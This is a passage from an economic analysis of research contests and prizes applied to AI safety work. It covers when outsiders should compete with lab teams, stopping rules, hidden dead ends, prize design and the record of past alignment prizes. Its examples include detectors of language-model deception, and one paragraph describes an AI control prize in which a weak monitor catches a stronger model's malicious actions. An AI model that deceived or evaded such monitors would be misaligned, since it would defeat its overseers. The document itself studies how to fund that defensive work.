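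Suppose a test that reveals the value costs 1. Each player does better by buying it, whatever the other does, so both buy it and end up with 14.6. Wärneryd finds the same outcome when two uninformed players can acquire information before a contest. Both do so, although neither gains from it. The players would save money by agreeing to share one test. If the test costs between 1.6 and 4.7, only one player should buy it.

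In the all-pay auction, the information is worth 18.8 to the only player who has it but nothing to a second buyer, because two fully informed players compete away the entire prize. These figures assume that each player knows whether the other has bought the information. A player who doesn't know should be wary of paying much for a test that rivals have probably already run.

Information also lets a player avoid competing for a worthless prize. In the example with V at 100 and p at 0.7, it is worth 2.8 to a player facing four informed rivals, although the player would not compete without it. It is worth 5.8 against two informed rivals but only about 0.6 against ten, because a newcomer who became informed would face too many equally informed rivals.

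Weaker evidence can also help. If a pilot raises the player's estimate from 70 to 84 percent, the player can enter against up to six informed rivals instead of three. The same pilot would be a waste of money against eight, because even an encouraging result would not justify entry.

### Outsiders and laboratory teams

These results apply, by inference, to academics and independent researchers who compete with teams inside AI companies. Those teams can run experiments on unreleased models and read internal results. Suppose four of them know whether a method for detecting deception works on the newest models, while an outsider puts the chance that it works at 70 percent. If the first team to demonstrate the method gets all the credit and nobody gains anything if it fails, the outsider should work on something else, even with equal skill and the same budget.

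The argument holds only if the company teams know when a direction is worthless, but often they will have only a discouraging result. Wärneryd's 2010 model allows for this by treating the two prize values as averages given what the informed player has seen. If a discouraging internal test still leaves a 30 percent chance of success, a lead that would be worth 100 if it succeeded is worth 30 on average, and the company teams keep competing for it. Because the prize then always has some value on average, the outsider should also compete if entry costs are low enough. Outsiders therefore have most reason to avoid questions that one internal experiment can settle, such as whether a published detector works on an unreleased model, and less reason to avoid open-ended problems on which companies' results are also inconclusive.

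The threshold formula also assumes that all the informed players have the same information. If each company has run a different experiment and kept the result private, company teams face a winner's curse too, and the formula gives the wrong threshold.

Sometimes an outsider can learn what the companies know just by watching what they do. In the model, informed teams work on a direction only if it has value. If several well-informed companies start hiring for the same problem, the outsider learns that the problem is probably worth solving and that the competition will be strong. A lack of visible activity is informative only if the companies would not have hidden their work.

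### Telling ignorance apart from a lack of money or access

If outsiders leave a field as more company teams join it, their lack of information may not be the reason. Suppose an outsider pays c for effort that costs a company 1, perhaps because the company gets cheaper computing time. Wärneryd points out that higher costs affect a player in the same way as a lower value of winning. The outsider then takes part only if

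pk/(k − 1) > c.

An outsider quits once it faces three informed companies if it is certain that the direction works but pays 1.5 times as much for effort as they do. An outsider with the same costs as the companies quits at the same point if it puts the chance of success at two thirds. The number of outsiders who leave therefore doesn't show whether they left because of higher costs or doubts about the direction. A large subsidy wouldn't show this either, because it would lower the cost of effort enough to bring both outsiders back.

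Changes that affect only one of the possible causes would provide more useful evidence. The table shows the model's predictions when the number of company teams is above the outsiders' threshold and only one cause is present.

| Change or comparison | If outsiders lack information | If outsiders lack money or access |
|---|---|---|
| A company credibly announces that a direction works, but releases no model or method | Outsiders return | Outsiders stay away |
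| Outsiders get the same computing time and model access as companies, but no internal results | Outsiders stay away | Outsiders return |
| Everyone already knows that a problem can be solved | Outsiders take part | Outsiders stay away |
| Failed attempts begin to earn some credit | Outsiders return, perhaps with little effort | Outsiders stay away |

The second change is hard to isolate, because outsiders with enough access to a model could run the decisive experiment themselves. The announcement is a better test, but it might also attract more company teams, which would discourage outsiders for a different reason. Comparing outsiders with newly formed company teams would help, since both would face the same extra competition.

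Asking outsiders what they believe would be cheaper. With four informed rivals, the threshold keeps out only those who put the chance of success at 75 percent or less. More optimistic outsiders who stay away must have another reason, but it could be small. Even an outsider who puts the chance at 90 percent would expect to gain only 1.5 from a prize of 100, so a modest entry cost or a slightly better project elsewhere would outweigh the gain.

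## Deciding when to stop if rivals' failures are hidden

So far, each team has decided once whether to enter and how much to spend. Real projects can run for years, and a team can quit at any time. It knows about its own failures but usually hears about its rivals only when they succeed, so it has to work out what to infer when it hears nothing.

### What silence reveals

Suppose a method for detecting deception has a 70 percent chance of working. If it works, each team that tries it has a 40 percent chance of succeeding each year, independently of the others. If it doesn't, nobody ever succeeds.

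A team spends a year on the method and gets nowhere. This had a 60 percent chance of happening if the method works and was certain to happen otherwise, so the team multiplies its odds by 0.6. They fall from 7 to 3 to 1.4 to 1, which is a probability of 58 percent. If three rivals also spent the year on the method and none has announced a success, each rival's silence multiplies the odds by another 0.6:

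(0.7/0.3) × 0.6^4 ≈ 0.30,

which is a probability of 23 percent.

As with the empty field in the third section, this calculation assumes that all three rivals tried. If each had only a 50 percent chance of having tried, its silence multiplies the odds by 0.8, and the estimate is 42 percent. The calculation also assumes that the rivals would have announced a success and that their chances of success were independent. If all three ran the same experiment, their silence counts as one failure, and the estimate is 46 percent.

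To decide when to stop, let V be the value of succeeding first and c the cost of a year's work, including what the team would gain from doing something else. Let λ be the rate of success if the method works. A 40 percent chance per year corresponds to a λ of about 0.51, because 1 − e^(−0.51) is 0.4. A team that puts the chance that the method works at p should continue as long as

p · λ · V > c.

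If V is 100 and c is 12, a team should stop when p falls to 23.5 percent. It would reach that point after about four years working alone, two years with one active rival, or one year with three. In each case the teams do four years of work in total, so the chance that somebody succeeds is 61 percent. Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016), in *Contests for Experimentation*, prove that the number of teams makes no difference in any contest of this kind, where the first team to succeed takes the whole prize and everyone hears about it at once.

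### When a rival gives up

Teams may also start with different private evidence. In the race that Moscarini and Squintani study, each firm sees only whether its rival is still working. A rival that stays must have fairly good evidence, so seeing it stay encourages the other firm. When one firm leaves, the remaining firm learns how weak its rival's evidence was. The remaining firm may then quit immediately and regret not having left earlier. Moscarini and Squintani call this the survivor's curse.

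Suppose two teams run private pilots on a method that has a 50 percent chance of working, and each pilot is right 70 percent of the time. Team A's pilot is encouraging and Team B's is discouraging. Team A will continue only if the method has at least a 31 percent chance of working. Team B has lower costs, so it needs only a 26.5 percent chance.

Team A would have stayed out after a discouraging pilot, so Team B infers from A's entry that A's pilot was encouraging. B's own pilot was discouraging, and it puts the chance of success at 50 percent. B would have entered after either result, so A learns nothing from B's entry and starts at 70 percent. After a year without success, A's estimate is 46 percent and B's is 26.5 percent, so B quits. B would have stayed if its pilot had been encouraging, so A now knows that it was discouraging. A lowers its own estimate to 26.5 percent and quits too.

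If the teams had shared their pilots at the start, A would have left after about nine months and B after about 15. Moscarini and Squintani therefore suggest that when firms with different costs drop a project at the same time, they may have been relying on each other's hidden evidence. They mention the "fifth generation" computer projects that Japan, the United States, Britain and a European programme began in the 1980s and abandoned in the early 1990s. But the publicly visible poor sales of the few machines these projects produced could also explain why they were abandoned, so the survivor's curse is not the only explanation.

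The first firm to leave can have the opposite regret. If the remaining firm carries on once it has both sets of evidence, the firm that left learns it quit too soon. The two mistakes have opposite effects on the total amount of research. In a 2007 draft of the paper, Moscarini and Squintani concluded that there is too little research overall if society is impatient enough for results, because pessimistic firms leave early.

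By inference, a safety team that stops because its grant ended or its lead researcher changed jobs reveals little about the method.

### Dead ends that nobody reports

Sometimes a team learns for certain that an approach cannot work. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2013) explains why the team might keep this to itself. In the paper's model, two firms start on a risky line of research that leads to either a valuable discovery or a dead end. A safe line offers a smaller but certain prize. Everyone sees a success, but only the firm that finds a dead end knows about it, and it can switch to the safe line in secret.

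Suppose the firms are equally fast and take about two years on average to get a result on either line. If the firm that finds the dead end publishes it, both firms switch and each has an even chance of winning the safe prize. If it says nothing, it has a 50 percent chance of winning the prize before its rival finds the dead end too. Even if the rival finds it first, the two then compete on equal terms. Keeping quiet therefore raises the firm's chance of winning from 50 to 75 percent, while the rival wastes a year on average. (This leaves out the possibility that the rival becomes suspicious and switches early.)

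Akcigit and Liu find that firms strictly prefer to hide dead ends if the safe prize has any value, however small, but gain nothing from hiding them if it has none.

Hidden dead ends also cause firms to abandon approaches that work. A firm that hears nothing from its rival must consider that the rival may have found a dead end and moved on. If the risky line starts with a 70 percent chance of being good, a year of silence from one rival lowers the estimate to about 61 percent, and two years lower it to about 54. The firm's own lack of results is not evidence here, because good and bad results take equally long to arrive. Eventually the firm may switch even though nobody has found a dead end, which would never happen if the firms shared what they knew. In the model, the slower firm is always the one that switches early.

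### Claiming success too early

Fear of being beaten can also make a team stop checking its results too soon. Suppose a team is 80 percent sure that its deception detector works. Announcing a working detector is worth 100 to the first team and 40 to the second, and announcing one that fails is worth −100. Another month of tests would show whether the detector works. Announcing now is worth 60 on average. Waiting is worth 80 on average if no rival is close, but less if a rival might announce first. The team does better to announce now if the chance of a rival announcing first, given that the detector works, is above 42 percent.

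Bai (2022), in *Private Information Acquisition and Preemption*, models two players who gather evidence in private before they either make an irreversible claim or drop out. Neither sees what the other has done. If both are fairly optimistic at the start, there is an equilibrium in which they immediately choose at random between claiming and dropping out, without gathering any evidence. This can happen even when evidence is free, because a player who stops to gather it risks letting the other claim first.

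Competition to be first makes teams rush, but hidden failures should make a careful team slower to claim success. Bai describes a 2021 model by Bobtcheff and colleagues in which claims are public but a rival may drop out in secret. A player about to claim first has to consider that the rival may have found a flaw and left. This is a form of the winner's curse, and players respond by gathering more evidence. In the detector example, suppose the rival's silence lowers the team's confidence from 80 to 70 percent. The team should then announce early only if the chance of being beaten is above 71 percent.

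*Experimentation, Learning, and Preemption* (Hoppe-Wewetzer, Katsenos and Ozdenoren, 2021) also finds that competition reduces experimentation. Sharing experimental results can increase both experimentation and welfare, depending on how uncertain it is whether a breakthrough is possible.

### When hiding successes keeps teams working

A funder can keep successes secret until the contest ends, so that teams are less discouraged when they hear of none. If the funder also splits the prize equally among all teams that succeed by the deadline, teams may keep working for longer.

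Halac and colleagues illustrate this with two teams that can each make two attempts. Deck and Kimbrough (2017), in *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, tested it with 56 people, most of them students. The prize was $40, each attempt cost $6, and there was an 80 percent chance that success was possible at all. The table shows what a second attempt is worth, before its cost, to someone whose first attempt failed. In the public contest, that person also knows the rival failed.

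| Contest | If each attempt succeeds 75% of the time when success is possible | If each succeeds 25% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Public successes, winner takes all | $3.75 | $6.06 |
| Hidden successes, winner takes all | $2.34 | $4.92 |
| Hidden successes, equal shares | $7.97 | $5.86 |

In the first column, a player who knows that both first attempts failed puts the chance that success is possible at only 20 percent, so a second attempt isn't worth $6. If successes are hidden, the rival may have succeeded, which would prove that success is possible. But that helps the player only if the prize is shared, because under winner-takes-all rules the prize would already be gone.

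When the success rate was 75 percent, participants made second attempts about 60 percentage points more often in the hidden, shared contest than in the public one. At 25 percent, there was no significant difference. In theory, a second attempt at that rate is worth more in the public contest, but only by 20 cents, so this result is weak evidence against the theory.

The theory failed more clearly in the hidden winner-takes-all contest. At a success rate of 75 percent, participants made second attempts about 43 percentage points more often than in the public contest, though a second attempt was a bad bet in both. People may dislike stopping when they haven't been told to. The order of the contests may also have affected the results, because every participant saw the hidden, shared contest first, although they could go back and change their answers.

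For larger contests, Halac and colleagues find that the best design depends on whether a team would keep working if it knew others had already succeeded. With n teams sharing the prize, a success is worth V/n, so it is worth continuing if λV/n is at least c. The next table applies this to four teams, with V = 100 and the same success rate as before.

| Cost of a year's work | Design most likely to produce a success |
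|---|---|
| Below 12.8 | Hide successes until the deadline and share the prize equally |
| 12.8 to 17.0 | Share equally, but announce when three teams have succeeded |
| 17.0 to 25.5 | Share equally, but announce when two teams have succeeded |
| 25.5 to 35.8 | Announce the first success and give that team everything |

Above 35.8, nobody would start. The table covers only contests that give all teams the same information and never pay a later success more than an earlier one.

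When the cost is 12, hiding successes and sharing the prize makes each team work for about 18 months instead of a year. The chance that somebody succeeds rises from 61 to 67 percent, but if the method doesn't work, the four teams waste 5.9 years of work in total instead of 4. Halac and colleagues show that this can still be worthwhile for a funder who counts the teams' costs, if the innovation is worth much more than the largest prize the funder can offer.

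This seems to describe many safety problems, but safety also gives a reason to disclose successes early. The model assumes that nobody benefits from hearing about a success early, but a working deception detector protects nobody while it is kept secret until a deadline.

### How sharing credit changes when teams stop

By changing what the losers get, a funder or a group of collaborators can also change when people stop. *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (Wu 2024) models several researchers who work on an uncertain project and can see one another's effort. It shows that they stop at the best point for the group only if a breakthrough by someone else leaves them exactly as well off as returning to their other work. If it would leave them worse off, they work too long to avoid being beaten, and if it would leave them better off, they stop too early and leave the work to others.

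For example, suppose each of two researchers can earn 10 a year from other work, which has a present value of 100 at a discount rate of 10 percent. A breakthrough is worth 300 to the pair and replaces their other income. The success rate is the same as before. Wu's formulas then imply the following stopping points.

| Winner's share | Other researcher's share | Chance that the project can work when they stop |
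|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | Between 6.5% and 9.8% |
| 200 | 100 | 19.6% |
| 150 | 150 | 39% |

The middle row is best for the pair. The size of the winner's reward doesn't affect whether they stop at the right time, because a larger total prize also justifies more research. Adding researchers makes any existing mistake worse.

Wu's result that winner-takes-all rules lead to too much research depends on the loser getting nothing. In many prize contests, the losers can return to their old jobs, so losing does them no further harm. Halac and colleagues accordingly find that a public winner-takes-all contest leads to the right amount of work if the prize equals the full value of the innovation. The stopping point that is best for the contestants as a group may also be too early for everyone else. This suggests that safety researchers who continue longer than their own interests justify may still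 benefit the public.

Competition can also make teams give up earlier than a single team would. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) studies two firms in a two-stage project whose first stage may be impossible. A firm that solves the first stage can publish the solution to claim a reward, but its rival can then use it to start on the second stage. In equilibrium, firms publish solutions they find early but keep later ones secret, hoping that the rival is about to quit.

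As time passes, each firm becomes more worried that its rival has a secret solution, which would halve the reward for finding another. But the same possibility gives it some hope that the first stage can be solved. The first effect is larger when research is expensive. If H is the rate of success in a solvable first stage and the two stages pay p₁ and p₂, one firm is more likely to finish the project than two rivals when

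H(p₁ + p₂)/2 < c.

As in the two-team version of the hidden contest, the test is whether a firm would continue if it knew that its rival had already succeeded and that it could get only half the prize.

In Song and Zhao's example with high costs, two firms quit after 0.59 years of work in total, and a single firm quits after 0.69. From these figures, the chance of solving the first stage is about 36 percent with two firms and 40 percent with one. With low costs, the chance is slightly higher with two firms, at 76.3 percent compared with 76.0 percent for one. These are also the chances of finishing the project, because the second stage costs nothing in the model and always succeeds eventually. The gap with high costs is small enough that a second team with different ideas, which the model excludes, could easily reverse it.

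### A rule for stopping

A team can combine these results in a rule that it sets before starting:

1. Calculate the lowest chance of success that justifies more work, c/(λV).
2. At regular reviews, lower the odds for the team's own lack of success and for the silence of each rival. Lower them by less for rivals that may not have tried or may be hiding a success.
3. If a rival leaves, find out why. Update the estimate immediately if it left because of its results.
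4. Stop when the estimate falls below the limit.

In the opening example, with V at 100 and c at 12, the team would stop after a year if it knew that three rivals were working. If each rival had only a 50% chance of having tried, the team would stop just before the end of its second year. The team should write down what it believes about its rivals, because a mistake about how many are active can change the stopping date by years.

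The rule assumes that, if the method works, the chance of success is the same every year. But a team often learns something from a failed year. Suppose a lone team's first year lowers the chance that the method works from 70 to 58 percent. If the method does work, though, what the team learned raises the next year's chance of success from 40 to 60 percent. The expected return on work then rises from 36 to 53 a year, so the project is more worthwhile than it was at the start. Teams that use this argument to continue should be able to say what they learned.

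### Who gains and loses when teams publish failures

Publishing a dead end saves rivals from repeating it. It also makes a team's silence weaker evidence of failure, so its rivals are less likely to abandon an approach that works. Akcigit and Liu give the example of the Polymath Project, in which the mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone to work on an unsolved problem on his blog. In 37 days, 27 people posted more than 800 comments and solved a more general version of the problem. Akcigit and Liu attribute the speed to everyone being able to see which ideas had failed. The participants weren't competing for a prize, though, and nobody knows how long the problem would have taken if failed ideas had been hidden.

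The case for publishing is weaker when a failure is inconclusive. A report that a team worked for a year without success makes rivals more pessimistic, but it doesn't show that the method can't work. In the four-team contest with a yearly cost of 12, the chance of a success would fall from 67 percent to at most 61 percent if every team knew how the others were doing. A report that explains why the attempt failed may be worth this loss, because it can help other teams choose a better approach.

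The team that publishes a dead end usually loses most. In the two-firm example, the publishing team's chance of winning the safe prize falls from 75 to 50 percent. Any team already working on the safe line also faces more competition. The rival gains, and a slower rival may gain the most because it is the one likely to switch too early.

Before either firm finds a dead end, however, both should want a rule that requires whoever finds it to publish it. Each firm is equally likely to be the one that finds it, so each has an even chance of winning the safe prize with or without the rule. The rule would save the two firms together about a year of wasted work. Once one firm has found a dead end, it has a reason to break the rule, so a funder may need to enforce it or pay for negative results.

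## Designing a prize for AI safety research

A funder must set a prize's rules before it knows who will enter or what they will find. Suppose a foundation offers 100 for a working method of detecting deception from a language model's internal activity, and the five researchers from the third section are the possible entrants. As before, the method has an even chance of working, and each researcher has privately run a test that is right 70 percent of the time. Each could instead do other work worth 40. If the method fails, the foundation pays nobody.

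### What counts as success

The simplest prize rule is a pass mark. In the regulatory scheme of Bornstein and colleagues, when there is only a pass mark, each company that takes part spends exactly what it takes to pass, and a company stays away if passing costs more than deployment is worth to it. An extra reward for the safer model in each pair makes companies aim above the mark. Bornstein and colleagues report that this reward raised safety by 20 percent and participation by 15 percent. In a research prize, a cluster of entries just above the required score would suggest that the funder needs a similar reward for better entries.

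The funder must also be able to recognise a good entry. In *AI safety prizes*, a post from July 2026, Delaney argues that prizes work best when a solution is much easier to check than to produce. Hardware that verifies how a data centre uses its chips is a promising subject, because a funder can specify what the device must do. Delaney doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment in the same detail and considers policy research a poor fit. AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is misaligned, falls in between. A funder could ask for a weak supervising model that catches a stronger model's malicious actions with a specified minimum reliability, using a limited amount of computing power.

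If a technical criterion is badly chosen, entrants will meet it without solving the problem. Using expert judges can avoid this, but entrants may then work on what they think the judges will like. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that briefly studied very large alignment prizes in 2022, suggests three checks on the prize question before launch. Nearly all alignment researchers should accept it, a survey of the intended entrants should be positive, and a sceptic should have tried to find flaws in it.

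The Alignment Research Center (ARC) found a way to judge contest entries on an unsolved problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to answer honestly about things it knows. According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, an entry could win if the judges would need a counterexample not already on a public list to defeat it. If several entries shared an idea, ARC could publish the idea with a counterexample, which all later entries had to answer. Even with this rule, the judges made many fuzzy decisions and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, as they admit in ARC's *ELK prize results*.

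### How large the prize should be

With a prize of 100, each optimist enters 41 percent of the time, and a method that works goes untried 18.8 percent of the time. The foundation wants to cut this to 5 percent. If x is again the chance that each researcher enters when the method works, it needs

(1 − x)^5 = 0.05,

which gives an x of 0.451. An entrant's chance of winning if the method works is then 0.95/(5 × 0.451), or 42.2 percent. An optimist has a 70 percent chance of being right about the method, so the prize V has to satisfy

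0.7 × 0.422 × V = 40.

This gives a prize of 135.6. The table repeats the calculation for other targets.

| Prize | Chance that a working method goes untried | Foundation's expected spending | Value of a solution that justifies the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18.8% | 40.6 | 218 |
| 117.2 | 10% | 52.7 | 361 |
| 135.6 | 5% | 64.4 | 628 |
| 158.2 | 2% | 77.5 | 1,307 |

The last column shows how much a solution must be worth to justify one more optimist entering. That entry makes a difference only if the method works and the other four stay out, which happens 6.4 percent of the time at a prize of 135.6. Since the entrant gives up 40, the extra entry is worthwhile only if a solution is worth at least 40/0.064, or about 628. Each further cut in the risk costs more, and a funder that values a solution at 300 should accept a risk of more than 10 percent.

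Gersbach and colleagues also find that the best prize rises with the value of the discovery, but may rise or fall with the number of people invited, because more rivals make each person less willing to search.

A prize that is too small attracts no one who wasn't already doing the work, and one that is too large leads people to duplicate each other's efforts. With a prize of 135.6, an average of 2.3 people try a method that works, compared with 1.4 with a prize of 100.

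The calculation treats every extra dollar as equally attractive, which may be wrong for very large sums. Rethink Priorities made an informed guess that a $1 billion alignment prize would not draw many more submissions than a $100 million one. The author spent about 16 hours on the study and had no experience running prizes.

### One winner or several

Gersbach and colleagues prove that, for a fixed total of prize money, a single prize gives the highest chance that somebody succeeds. The funder pays a second prize only if two people succeed, so some of the money may go unpaid, and potential entrants take this into account.

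A funder that can keep unspent money may still gain by splitting a prize in two, but in an example from the same paper, this helps only because the original prize was too large. Two people have search costs anywhere between 0 and 1, anyone who searches succeeds, and the discovery is worth 2 to the funder. With one prize of 1, somebody succeeds 89 percent of the time and the funder gains 0.89 on average. With prizes of 0.75 and 0.25, the chance of success falls to 84 percent, but the funder's average gain rises to 0.96. A single prize of 0.67 raises it further, to 1.

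This argument assumes that everyone who succeeds is equally likely to come first. In safety research, a newcomer may expect to lose to an established researcher every time, so a single prize gives them no reason to enter. If the same well-known people keep winning and the number of entries falls, the funder should consider smaller prizes for more people. Sharing the prize can also keep teams working longer when the funder hides successes until the deadline, as in the contests Halac and colleagues studied.

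### Telling entrants about each other

The five researchers decided without seeing who else had entered. Suppose the foundation instead asks them one at a time, in a fixed order, and publishes each answer.

If the first researcher is an optimist, they enter. A second optimist then has two encouraging results and puts the chance of success at 84 percent. Half of the prize is worth 42 to them, so they enter too. A third entrant could expect at most 31, so nobody else joins. If the first researcher stays out, the others infer a discouraging test. An optimist in second place then puts the chance of success at 50 percent and enters alone. If the second researcher also stays out, an optimist in third place puts the chance at only 30 percent, and nobody enters.

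A working method therefore goes untried only if the first two researchers both had discouraging tests, which happens 9 percent of the time. This halves the risk without raising the prize, although the foundation's expected spending rises from 40.6 to 45.5 because it pays out more often. However, three later researchers with encouraging tests may stay away because the first two did. The foundation also has to fix the order, because people who can choose when to register have a reason to wait and see what others do. A rush of registrations on the last day would be a sign of this.

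Announcing the number of rivals after entry closes can affect who enters only through expectations, but it may also affect effort. In the experiment by Boosey and colleagues, entrants who knew the number of rivals spent more if they had given up a high outside payment, but less if they had given up a low one. Safety researchers tend to have good alternatives, so disclosure may lead them to put in more effort, though this is an inference from one experiment. The extra effort helps the funder if it improves the winning entry, but it makes the next contest less attractive to anyone who lost.

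### Publishing the funder's own evidence

A funder may have run its own tests, and it has to decide whether to publish them. Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2015), in *The Value of Public Information in Common-Value Tullock Contests*, show that in a lottery contest the effect on contestants depends on how the cost of effort curves. They assume that all contestants have the same information. If effort x costs d(x), the measure that matters is

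R(x) = x · d″(x)/d′(x),

where d′ is the cost of one more unit of effort and d″ is the rate at which that cost rises. If R increases with effort, public information never lowers the contestants' average gain. If R decreases, it never raises it. If R is constant, as it is when every unit costs the same, information makes no difference to the average gain.

Suppose all five researchers enter a lottery contest for a prize of 100, believe the method has a 70 percent chance of working, and have no private evidence. If every unit of effort costs 1, each spends 11.2 and gains 2.8 on average, as in the fourth section. If the foundation announces whether the method works, each spends 16 if it does and nothing if it doesn't. Average spending and average gain are still 11.2 and 2.8.

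Now suppose each unit of effort costs more as researchers work longer hours, so that x units cost x + x²/20. Without an announcement, each researcher puts in 6.7 units and gains 5.0. With an announcement, each puts in 8.6 units if the method works and nothing if it doesn't. Average effort falls to 6.0, and the average gain rises to 5.4.

In both cases, announcing the evidence increases the effort that goes into a method that works. Secrecy would give higher average effort in the second case, but work on a method that fails produces nothing useful here.

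Publishing weak evidence has a drawback, because it also affects entry. In the example of five researchers with private tests, suppose the foundation publishes a test of its own that is also right 70 percent of the time. An encouraging result lowers the chance that a working method goes untried from 18.8 to 8.8 percent. A discouraging result raises it to 55 percent, because only 16 percent of optimists still enter. On average, a working method goes untried 22.7 percent of the time, more often than if the foundation had published nothing, but the average number of people working on a method that fails drops from 0.61 to 0.42. Conclusive evidence doesn't have this drawback, since it cuts the chance that a working method goes untried to about 4 percent and ends all work on a method that fails.

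The foundation could also publish a discouraging result and raise the prize. Keeping such results secret may lead less informed entrants to quit if others already know what the funder knows, as in Wärneryd's model.

Entries that repeat what a funder already knows are a sign that the funder has published too little. ARC released a long report and a list of counterexamples before its contest, but found that most submissions explored approaches it had already considered. It wrote that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. The repetition was probably less of a problem for ARC than it would have been for other funders, because ARC also intended the contest to help people understand the problem.

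### Supporting entrants before the result

The foundation could keep the prize at 100 and pay each entrant a grant, instead of raising the prize to 135.6. At the level of entry that meets the 5 percent target, a prize of 100 is worth 29.5 to an optimist, so a grant of 10.5 would bring the total to 40.

Both options have the same expected cost. The larger prize adds 35.6 to a payment that the foundation makes 47.5 percent of the time, which comes to 16.9. The grant goes to 1.61 entrants on average, which also comes to 16.9. (Total spending rises by 23.8 in both cases, because the foundation also pays the original 100 more often.)

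The costs match because anyone can enter and the researchers don't mind risk. Optimists enter until doing so is worth 40. The foundation therefore pays each entrant 40 on average, in some form, and 1.61 entrants cost 64.4. Paying only for success saves nothing, since entrants demand a larger prize to make up for the chance of failure.

The same reasoning applies to a third option, in which the foundation pays 35 to every entrant who documents a failure when the method doesn't work. This also costs 16.9, but the three options differ in how much they appeal to pessimists.

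| Form of support | Extra expected cost | Value of entry to an optimist | Value of entry to a pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prize raised by 35.6 | 16.9 | 40 | 17.1 |
| Grant of 10.5 to each entrant | 16.9 | 40 | 23.1 |
| 35 for each documented failure | 16.9 | 40 | 37.1 |

A pessimist whose other work was worth 35 would enter for the failure payment but not for the other two. Delaney cites applicants' private information as a reason to prefer prizes, and the table supports this. A larger prize is the best way to attract people with encouraging evidence and keep the rest away.

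Three problems can make the costs unequal. One is that people dislike risk. Suppose each researcher values money by its square root, so four times as much money is only twice as good. The next table shows what it would take to reach the 5 percent target, counting savings as part of each researcher's money.

| Researchers | Prize needed without a grant | Extra cost | Grant needed with a prize of 100 | Extra cost |
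|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent to risk | 135.6 | 16.9 | 10.5 | 16.9 |
| Averse to risk, with savings of 100 | 162.7 | 29.8 | 13.7 | 22.1 |
| Averse to risk, with no savings | 459.4 | 170.7 | 19.4 | 31.1 |

Lack of savings makes risk much harder to bear, and a researcher who can't pay for rent and computing time during the project can't enter, however large the prize. Delaney recognises both problems and suggests combining prizes with advance funding.

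The third problem is that some people will take a grant without doing the work, which favours prizes. If the foundation can't tell who is working, all five researchers can claim 10.5 and keep their other jobs. The foundation then spends 52.5 on grants, and no more people enter than before. If it can catch half of the pretenders before it pays them, it has to double the grant to make working worthwhile. Payments to genuine entrants and undetected pretenders then come to about 69. This suggests using grants for people whose work a funder can check along the way and prizes for people it knows nothing about.

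A funder might also pay one chosen expert and leave the prize open to everyone else. Gersbach and colleagues show that this can lower the chance of finding the answer, because the expert discourages the others. In one example, two people with mostly high costs have a 31.1 percent chance of finding the answer between them. Adding an expert who succeeds 10.9 percent of the time lowers the overall chance to 29.2 percent. An internal team therefore has to be good enough to make up for discouraging other people.

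### Paying for partial and negative results

Prizes discourage people from sharing early results, so several teams may repeat the same steps. To address this, Delaney proposes paying for partial results and promising failures, on condition that the team publishes them.

In the two-firm example from the previous section, hiding a dead end raised a firm's chance of winning the safe prize by 25 percentage points. A funder therefore has to pay the firm at least a quarter of that prize's value to make disclosure worthwhile. Without disclosure, the rival would waste a year on average, so paying for it is efficient if a year's work costs more than publishing. Payment should depend on an explanation that others can check. Otherwise, the funder will mostly buy reports that a team's attempt failed, which can make rivals give up too early.

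ARC's rules offered money for proposals that came with new counterexamples, even though a counterexample shows that the proposal fails. ARC also gave $1,000 to entries that fell short of a prize but had some merit.

### The record of safety prizes

The AI Alignment Prize, which ran for four rounds from late 2017, has the most complete record. The table's figures come from *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, which gives a total of $50,000, although the four rounds add up to $60,000.

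| Prize | Entries | Winners | Paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, round 1 | 40 | 6 | $15,000 | $375 |
| Round 2 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| Round 3 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| Round 4 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |
| ELK prize | 197 | 32, plus 24 honourable mentions | $274,000 | $1,391 |
| Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest | 135 | 6 | $225,000 | $1,667 |

Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano called the prize's first round a success in *From Announcement* and tripled the planned payment of $5,000. By the fourth round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev wrote in *Announcement* that the prize had stimulated a lot of good work, but that participation was falling and the prize wasn't worth continuing in its current form. In the comments on that post, one organiser said the prize had offered too little money and prestige. The organiser thought ten times the money might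 have brought growth, but expected it to attract mostly bad entries.

The fall in entries is hard to explain by money alone. The payment per entry rose more than fivefold, which should have drawn people back if they all had similar chances. One commenter expected entries to level off for this reason. Other comments suggest why they kept falling. One entrant felt in round two that the winning work was more polished than they could hope to match. Others thought the prize went to people who would have done the work anyway. If most potential entrants thought they had little chance against the professionals, the average payment would have meant little to them. But there were only four rounds, of different lengths, so a loss of novelty could also explain the pattern.

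There is also some evidence that the prize led to new work. One participant said that without it they would probably not have written an essay on their research agenda, or would have written it much later. Another had considered writing more to win the money but never did.

The ELK prize drew far more entries. ARC had offered up to $50,000 for a single proposal, though no award in the final results exceeded $20,000. Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that eight of the 25 entrants in an early batch won a total of $70,000. ARC was surprised by the number and quality of submissions and said several contained ideas or counterexamples new to it. The essay *Consider trying the ELK contest* describes the contest as mostly a way to find researchers to hire. By that standard, an entry that rediscovered a known idea could still succeed by showing that its writer could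 do the work.

The AI Worldviews Contest asked for arguments that might change the views of Open Philanthropy, a large funder, about when transformative AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, says a different panel could reasonably have picked different winners. That makes the contest more like a lottery than an all-pay auction for someone deciding whether to enter. The funder also gave $75,000 to a forecasting tournament that had finished before the contest was announced, and called the tournament's results the best recent challenge to its views. The contest paid its six winners three times as much in total, so it may not have been the cheapest way to find such challenges.

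Two other contests paid for tests of AI systems. The Inverse Scaling Prize offered a pool of $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Its organisers awarded eleven third prizes and no first or second prizes, so they spent only a fraction of the pool. SafeBench, run by the Center for AI Safety, divided $250,000 among eight safety benchmarks.

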